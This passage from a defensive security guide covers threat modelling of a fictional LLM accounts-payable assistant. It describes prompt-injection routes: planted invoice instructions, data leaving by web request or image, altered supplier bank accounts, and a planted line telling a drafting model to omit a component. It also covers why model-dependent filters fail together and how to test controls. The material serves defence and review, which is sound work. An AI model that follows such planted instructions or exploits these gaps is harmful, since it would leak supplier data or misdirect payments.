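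If nobody has measured how often both filters miss the same attack, the reviewer shouldn't multiply their separate miss rates. Two filters together can't miss more than the better one misses alone, so if the better one misses 10% of the tested attacks, the reviewer can safely say that the pair misses at most 10% of them. Claiming a lower rate requires evidence that the filters fail on different attacks.

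### Finding shared causes

Enforced controls can also share causes of failure. To find these causes, the reviewer asks what single fault, theft or mistake would defeat two entries in the matrix.

| Shared cause | Example | How both controls fail | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | The input classifier and a checking model use the same language model | Text that misleads one probably misleads the other | Model and version behind each control |
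| Same credentials | The assistant's account can edit both supplier records and the table behind the daily report | A stolen key can change a bank account and erase the report entry | Permissions of every account involved |
| Same administrator | One person can edit the email rule, the web proxy's list and the report settings | One error or stolen login can disable all three | List of people who can change each setting |

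Buying models from different developers removes less of the shared cause of errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three developers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These tests concerned general questions and forecasts, but Yang's judges from different companies also missed many of the same harmful actions.

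The remedy for credentials and administrators is to separate them. Matsuoka recommends keeping an agent's policy in a part of the system with its own authentication and verifying the policy at the start of each session. The company could also have the payment system produce the daily report, using an account that the assistant and its administrator can't edit. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes the equivalent recommendation for machinery, where protection channels are less likely to fail together if they measure different things and use different power sources.

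### Ranking what remains

Many risk registers score each scenario by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 5, although nobody has shown that a likelihood of 4 is twice a likelihood of 2. A rare leak of every supplier's records and a frequent spelling mistake could both score 5. A more useful way to rank the assistant's scenarios is to ask which controls remain when the model-dependent ones are crossed out, who can start the scenario, and whether the company can undo the harm.

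| Scenario | What remains | Who can start it | Can the company undo the harm? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Any supplier's record can leave by web request or image | Anyone with an email address | No | First |
| S2 | A payment can go to the wrong account if the report comes too late | Anyone with an email address | Perhaps, by recovering the money | First |
| S3 | The company pays a false invoice | A supplier already in the database | Perhaps | Second |
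| S5 | Altered invoices mislead the clerk or the assistant | The converter's operator or an intruder there | Perhaps | Second |
| S6 | An honest supplier's payment goes astray | Nobody has to; a mistake is enough | Perhaps | Second |
| S4 | One clerk's sessions skip checks for up to 30 days | Anyone, but a false invoice must follow | Perhaps | Third |

The first group contains scenarios that any outsider can start and that no enforced control reliably stops before they cause harm. S4 ranks third because enforced controls already limit it and it depends on a later event. The table doesn't rank S1 against S2 because weighing leaked bank details against lost money is a business decision.

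A reviewer who is unsure of an answer can try the alternative to see whether the doubt matters. If the company couldn't prove that each clerk has a separate notes store, a planted note might affect everyone and S4 would move up, so that doubt merits a written question to the company. Doubt about whether five or ten people work for the converter's operator doesn't merit one, because S5 stays where it is either way.

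### Choosing the smallest change

The reviewer can now look for a step that several scenarios share. To compare the options, the reviewer can use Nagaraja and Bahsi's cost scale, which runs from level 1, a minor setting that one engineer can change, to level 4, a programme across the whole organisation. The scale counts engineering, continuing work and inconvenience to users. The levels below are rough estimates for the fictional company.

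| Change | What it closes or limits | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Database rejects changes to bank accounts and telephone numbers from the assistant's account | Blocks the altered record in S2 and S6, and similar changes that start from a planted note (S4) or an altered invoice (S5) | 1–2 |
| B. Ordinary software compares account numbers and returns only "match" or "no match"; the lookup tool stops returning them | Prevents a note from skipping the check in S4; limits the bank details that can leave in S1 | 2 |
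| C. Company removes web fetch and strips images from summaries | Closes the two open exits in S1 | 2 |
| D. Payment system waits until the employee who ordered the work confirms the amount | Blocks payment for work that nobody ordered in S3, and altered amounts in S5 | 3 |
| E. Company adds a second input classifier | Makes S1, S2 and S4 less likely; closes none of them | 2 |

Change A is the best place to start because one permission setting removes an essential step from both S2 and S6. The assistant can then no longer make the change for the attacker, and finance staff have to enter genuine changes themselves. Someone could still send staff a false request directly, so they need the telephone call-back.

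After choosing A, the reviewer should judge the other changes only by what they add to it. In Yang's results, extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but caught nothing that got past any group of three judges. Similarly, another control on bank-account changes would add little once the database rejects them all.

Change B deals with S4 because the comparison no longer depends on the assistant's notes. It only limits S1, because the morning's invoices still show account numbers, which can leak through a web request. Change C prevents this, but clerks could no longer have the assistant check a supplier's website, so the company has to decide whether that convenience justifies the remaining exposure. S3 remains open until the company adopts D, which is the most expensive of the five changes because it affects every department that orders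 work.

### Comparison with attack-path scoring

In their attack-path scoring, Nagaraja and Bahsi also place each defence at a step on the route. They leave alerts and logs out of the exploitability score because these don't make a single attack any harder. For the prompt-injection route in their healthcare example, the scores out of 10 were:

| Treatment | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7.5 | None |
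| Harden one precondition | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden every precondition | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden the execution step | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden every precondition and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The table shows diminishing returns from adding controls. Once the company has hardened every precondition, human approval doesn't improve the score, because the hardest required stage already determines the score for the route. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this as a way to avoid redundant controls, but note that approval may still be worthwhile as a fail-safe.

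The scores distinguish between routes less well before treatment. Of the study's 15 attack branches, 13 scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most branches start from the network with no special access, and that each goal has one high impact. They advise readers to use the scores for comparison and the trees to see the differences.

A larger problem is that the method doesn't separate enforced controls from those that depend on the model. It treats delimiters around outside text as raising an attack's complexity from low to high, which lowers the score. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, however, adaptive attackers usually defeated similar prompt marking. The method also assumes that a defence can only make a step harder, not remove it. If the reviewer used these formulas and counted the clerk's request as user interaction, S2 would start at 6.5. Change A might then count as requiring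 high privileges, which would lower the score to 4.5, even though the assistant could no longer alter the account number.

S3 and S6 don't fit the scoring method because S3 exploits no technical flaw and S6 has no attacker. A reviewer with dozens of conventional attack routes could rank them by score, then apply the matrix to the most serious ones and to every scenario the method can't score.

### Writing a finding

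An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers first used assurance cases for safety and later adapted them to security. IDA's *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* notes that many people have found them hard to write because few worked examples exist.

The claim should be narrow enough to check. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) breaks broad principles into claims that an assessor can support with documents, interviews or test results. "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" is too broad to support in this way. For the assistant after change A, a finding could read:

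| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the design of 17 June, the assistant can't change a supplier's bank account number, even if the model tries to |
| Argument | The assistant reaches the supplier database through one account. The database rejects changes to the account-number field from that account. S2 and S6 both require such a change |
| Evidence | Database permissions exported on 17 June; list of the assistant's credentials; architecture diagram |
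| Assumption | The credential list is complete, the running database matches the export, and nobody has changed the permissions since |

An assumption is a statement that the writer accepts without proof. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it this way for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as trees. Writing assumptions down lets the company check them or ask a tester to do so.

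*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets a stricter test by requiring evidence to distinguish the claim from its alternatives. The company's written policy fails this test because it would read the same whether or not the database rejected the change. The permission export passes because a different permission would produce a different export. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) also allows no transfer of evidence between deployments, so an export from another customer's installation wouldn't support the claim. Several documents that all copy one diagram don't provide independent support either.

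*Assurance 2.0* also calls for writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how doubt can remain in the evidence, the reasoning, and the circumstances around the system. For this finding, the credential list might be incomplete. The argument might leave out a stored program in the database that runs with higher privileges than the assistant and changes account numbers. A developer might later give the assistant a new account.

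The reviewer can resolve the doubt about stored programs by asking for a list of those the assistant's account may run. If none can change an account number, the reviewer records the question and the answer with the finding. If any can, the claim is false. If the company can't supply the list, the claim remains unsupported, though not disproved.

Under the NCSC's method, as Duncan A describes it in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, when evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessor reports a risk that the product has not been shown to manage. The missing list would therefore lead to this entry: "The company has not shown that stored programs cannot change supplier account numbers on the assistant's behalf. If one can, S2 and S6 remain possible."

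The entry also needs an owner and a condition for reopening it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on assurance for robots, recommends stating which changes or observations require restricting or rechecking a claim. For the bank-account claim, these would include a new credential, a new tool that reaches the supplier database, or any edit to the permissions exported on 17 June.

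## How accurate paper reviews are, and what they must leave to testing

A control matrix can cover only the scenarios that the reviewer found. Researchers have measured how many threats people find and miss when they work from diagrams and documents, and how many of their reported threats are wrong. These experiments all used conventional software, so their figures are only a rough guide to reviews of agents.

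### What people find and miss

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen gave 57 master's students the design of a system for publishing digital newspapers. Teams of three to five each drew a data flow diagram from about 50 pages of documentation and applied STRIDE to each element, using a catalogue of typical threats. Security experts then marked the reports.

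In the first two years of the study, the average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and missed 38.7. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but teams found only 36% of those that applied. Results ranged from one team that found 53 threats and missed 2 to another that found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours on the task didn't find more correct threats, but teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder did. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a list is complete.

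Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested whether examining pairs of interacting components reveals more threats than examining each component separately. They gave 110 students, working in teams, the design of a home monitoring system with sensors and a cloud service. The 14 teams that examined components separately found 62% of the threats, while the 13 teams that examined pairs found 49%.

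This result doesn't support Schneider's argument that reviewing one component at a time misses multi-step attacks. It doesn't refute the argument either, because neither group traced a whole route from an input to a harm, and the pairwise method came with a more complicated reference table. About 30% of reported threats were duplicates, so the length of a threat list is a poor measure of its coverage.

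In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours instead of four. Fewer than half of the reported threats were correct. This was partly due to strict marking, which counted a threat without a description as wrong. One team also submitted 63 wrong threats and only 7 correct ones.

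| Study and method | Teams | Reported threats that were correct | Applicable threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, system with access controls | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, single components | 14 | About 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs of components | 13 | About 60% | 49% |
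| Mbaka and Tuma, single components | 12 | 40% | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, pairs of components | 10 | 43% | Not measured |

Students in all three studies had trouble with repudiation, and those in the two later studies also identified few elevation-of-privilege threats. The accounts-payable assistant's shared database account creates both kinds of problem. A reviewer should therefore make a separate pass for these two categories.

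There is less evidence about professionals. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations. At each organisation, one team used ordinary STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a version that starts from valuable assets and follows whole scenarios. Both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. This favours working along routes, although with so few teams the difference could come from the people involved.

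### Whether catalogues help

In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (2023), Labunets, Massacci and colleagues asked 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies to assess a remotely operated airport control tower. Only some had a catalogue of threats and controls. Independent specialists rated their work from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Group | People | Average for threats | Average for controls |
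|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without one | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Non-experts with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The catalogue appears to have helped the experts a great deal, though the group was so small that one unusual person could shift the average. The experts who had the catalogue didn't rate the method as more useful than those without it did.

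It is less clear whether a catalogue can replace expertise. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues reported in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls in security risk* that non-experts with catalogues produced work of the same quality as experts without them. In the 2023 analysis, Labunets and colleagues could not show either that these groups differed or that they were equivalent. A company shouldn't rely on the earlier result to replace a security specialist with a threat list.

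The choice of catalogue made little measurable difference to the quality of beginners' results. Eighteen students used either a 155-page catalogue written for air traffic or a general one of about 2,500 pages, and they considered the shorter one more useful. *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, by Labunets, Paci and Massacci, describes the same comparison with 18 students, so it probably reports the same experiment.

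The shorter catalogue listed controls beside each threat, and one participant called finding them "really a mechanical task". Listing them this way saves time, but it can lead to the SI-10 error described earlier, where a company adopts the listed control in a form that doesn't affect the scenario.

### How far these results transfer to agents

None of the systems in these experiments contained a language model, so the participants did not have to consider whether a stranger's email could determine the next tool call or a saved note could affect the system weeks later. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for threat modelling of applications built on language models, warns that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to these models. Reviewers of agents may therefore miss more threats than the students did.

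Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it was in their catalogue, applied to the system and didn't appear in the report. Catalogues for agents are newer and change often, so a similar study of agents could understate the number of missed threats.

Other differences favour the reviewer of an agent. Professionals may do better than students, and the accounts-payable assistant has only seven tools. Missing a catalogue entry also matters less if another scenario leads to the same control. For example, a reviewer who overlooked web pages as a source of S2 could still recommend that the database reject changes to account numbers, which would block that route too.

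The experiments show that incomplete threat lists are a serious problem even when people use a structured method and a catalogue, but they don't provide a miss rate for agent reviews. They also contain little evidence about the second half of the work, deciding whether a control stops a threat. Labunets and colleagues rated the quality of the controls people chose, but nobody in these studies checked a completed control matrix against a running system.

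### Language models as assistant reviewers

A language model can draft a threat list within minutes, but researchers have tested only parts of this task. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave several models six threats to 5G mobile networks and compared the STRIDE categories they assigned with a baseline. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) also used six 5G threats, and examined whether training on security and telecoms material improved models' knowledge of the task. It reports that models invented content, used labels outside the six STRIDE categories, and gave explanations that contradicted their labels.

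In these classification tests, the model receives the threat and only has to name its type. A model could do this perfectly and still overlook S4 in a diagram. Six threats are also too few for a reliable error rate, because one mistake changes the score by about 17 percentage points.

*Auspex* (2025) describes a system that drafts whole threat models, which is closer to a reviewer's work. In its evaluation, experts judged whether each drafted scenario was a false positive and corrected its STRIDE categories. This can reveal invented threats, but counting missed ones would also require a list that experts had written before seeing the draft. The experts also said whether combining the tool with human expertise improved the experience of threat modelling, which measures satisfaction, not accuracy.

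None of the three evaluations tests whether a model can decide which control stops which scenario. Until someone tests this, a reviewer should treat a model's entries in a control matrix as suggestions. It makes sense for the reviewer to list scenarios first and then ask the model for additions, so that the model's output doesn't narrow the reviewer's search. Each addition should name a source, an end point and the arrows between them on the diagram. If those arrows don't exist, the reviewer either rejects the scenario or asks the company whether the diagram is incomplete.

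The documents under review may also contain untrusted content. The converter's operator writes its description, and could plant a sentence there instructing the drafting model to leave the converter out of its draft. A reviewer who relied on the draft alone might miss the omission.

### Threat modelling in the build process

Some tools generate a threat model from code each time a developer proposes a change. Leath and Huang (2026) describe their open-source tool for this, TITO, in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. TITO identifies calls to language models, tools and stored memory in the code, and traces data between them. It can then block a change that introduces a critical threat.

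Leath and Huang, who are promoting their own tool, TITO, report that in a demonstration it scanned an assistant with five kinds of tool in about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. They don't compare the nine threats with an expert's list, so nobody can tell how many TITO missed. They also claim that teams change their habits after adopting it, but give no measurements.

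TITO's most useful feature is probably its comparison between versions. It can limit its report to the threats that a proposed change introduces or alters, so a developer who adds a tool sees the consequences before the change takes effect. This addresses a weakness of written reviews, which become outdated when someone edits a prompt or connects a new memory store. But if the first scan missed a threat, a later comparison is unlikely to report it.

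The scan covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, because code contains little evidence about the rest. It could detect that the accounts-payable assistant updates supplier records, but it would probably miss that the next payment goes to whatever account number is in the record, unless the payment system's code were in the same repository.

Long lists of recommendations are also a problem. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and its ranking favoured measures that covered the most threats, such as encryption and better storage of passwords and keys. Neither would stop S2, in which the assistant uses a valid account to make the change. A reviewer can use an automated scan to find where to look again, but still has to match controls to routes.

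### What documents can't settle

Even a careful review leaves three questions open: whether the running system matches the diagram, how often a model-dependent control fails, and whether there are attack routes that nobody has found. The company's staff can narrow each question without attacking the system by producing evidence for the reviewer to read.

| Open question | Evidence that requires no attack | What remains unknown |
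|---|---|---|
| Does the running system match the diagram? | Dated configuration exports, policy unit tests, static checks, log samples | Settings outside the exports, and changes made since |
| How often does a model-dependent control fail? | Existing test reports, model version, safeguard settings | The failure rate in this system, especially against attackers who adapt |
| Do unknown routes exist? | Network logs, code search, a second reviewer's list | Routes that nobody has used or thought of |

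An early review may have little of this evidence. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that detailed deployment configurations often become available only late in development or after deployment. The reviewer should record the design's intended settings as assumptions and replace them with exports once those exist.

A policy unit test gives a rule an invented request and checks the decision, without sending the request anywhere. For the assistant's email rule, the company could keep tests like these:

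| Proposed email | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| To the signed-in clerk only | Allow |
| To one approved contact, no attachment | Ask the clerk |
| To one approved contact, with a stranger in "bcc" | Deny |
| To one approved contact, with an attachment | Deny |
| To one approved contact, after three emails in the session | Deny |

If the third test returned "ask", the reviewer would know that the rule doesn't check "bcc". Passing all five shows that the rule returns the intended decisions in those cases, but not that every email reaches the rule.

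A static check, which examines code or settings without running the system, could list every place in the assistant's code that contacts the mail server and flag any that bypass the policy engine. CaMeLoT applies a similar idea to an agent's plan.

Log samples then show what happened in ordinary use. The mail server and the policy engine keep separate records, so each email from the assistant should have a matching decision. An email without one proves that a path around the policy engine exists. A month with no unmatched emails is weaker evidence that no such path exists, because a path that nobody used that month would not appear in the logs.

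Logs are less useful for measuring a classifier. They show how many invoices it withheld, and a person can check how many of those were genuine. But measuring its miss rate requires a collection of known attacks. If clerks read 300 emails that the classifier had let through and found no planted instructions, that might be because nobody had attacked. For the miss rate, the reviewer depends on existing test reports and has to check that the model, safeguards and task in them match the company's own.

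For unknown routes, the reviewer can compare a month of outbound network records with the diagram. Every destination should have an arrow, and one without an arrow is a flow that the drawing left out. A second reviewer who works separately can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If one finds *a* scenarios, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

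*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

With 12 and 10 scenarios, 8 of them in common, the two reviewers have found 14 between them, and the formula estimates a total of 15. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers' finds are independent, but reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult threats, as the students did with repudiation, so the true total is probably higher.

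### Turning assumptions into test questions

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) observes that reviewers usually leave their assumptions implicit. Most of the teams in Tuma and Scandariato's experiment wrote down few assumptions or none. When a report omits its assumptions, a reader can't tell which findings depend on a fact that nobody checked.

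The reviewer lists each unproven assumption on its own line, with the scenarios that depend on it, the evidence so far and the person who can settle it. If documents can't settle an assumption, the reviewer writes a question for a test team that has the owner's permission.

Take the assumption "the policy engine checks every email", on which the email rule's effect in S1 depends. If it were false, some emails would reach the mail server without a decision, such as any notifications that the supplier database sends. The question for the testers could therefore read:

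- **Question:** In a test copy of the assistant with the settings of 17 June, can any action by the assistant cause an email that the policy engine has not checked?
- **Method:** Run every tool that can cause an email, including supplier updates that trigger notifications, with invented suppliers and test mailboxes.
- **Pass criterion:** Every email in the mail server's log has a matching decision that permitted it. One unmatched email is a failure.
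- **If it fails:** Mark the email route in S1 as open and find the component that sent the message.

The reviewer should agree the criterion with the company before the test, because afterwards there is a temptation to explain a failure away. Other assumptions about the assistant lead to questions such as these:

| Assumption | Question for the test team | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The database rejects changes to account numbers | Can the assistant's account change one by any operation available to it? | The database refuses every attempt and no number changes |
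| Each session opens only its clerk's notes | Does a harmless note from one test clerk appear in another's session? | It appears in none of the next five sessions |
| The classifier withholds planted instructions | How many of 300 test invoices with planted instructions reach the model? | No more than the limit the company set beforehand |
| Staff can cut off the assistant quickly | How long do its credentials work after staff revoke them? | No tool call succeeds after one minute |

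For an enforced control, one success disproves the claim. A model-dependent control needs a rate, and the number of attempts limits what the company can conclude. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* is about 3% for 100 attempts and about 1% for 300. A test with 300 attempts and no successes therefore can't support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand gets through. The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test. It doesn't hold if reworded copies of an attack are counted as new attempts, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

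### What should reopen a review

A review describes the system on a particular date, so the company should agree in advance which changes to the system require reopening the review, and make someone responsible for reporting them.

| Change | Example | What the reviewer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can schedule payments | Trace every untrusted source to the new tool, and check that the policy engine covers it |
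| New data source | Suppliers can write to the assistant through a web portal | Record who can write to it, and trace it to every harmful end point |
| New model | The provider replaces the current version | Discard the old attack success rates and ask for tests of the new version |
| Wider permissions | The assistant's account can create suppliers | Compare the permissions with each task, and recheck every finding about that account |

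The last example could undo an earlier finding. The database rejects changes to account numbers from the assistant's account, but a new supplier has no existing number to change. Unless the rule also covers new records, a planted instruction could make the assistant create a false supplier with the attacker's account number, and money could be sent there even though the original claim was still true.

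Adding one input to the diagram can also add several combinations of input and harm to review. A supplier portal would add four to the assistant's original twelve, even if nobody changed a tool.

The build process can report new tools and prompt changes automatically, since both appear in the code. It won't detect when an administrator widens a permission directly in the database, or when a provider updates a model under the same name. The company can catch permission changes by comparing a fresh export of the permissions with the reviewed one every month. For model updates, it can specify the exact model version in its settings or require the provider to announce changes.
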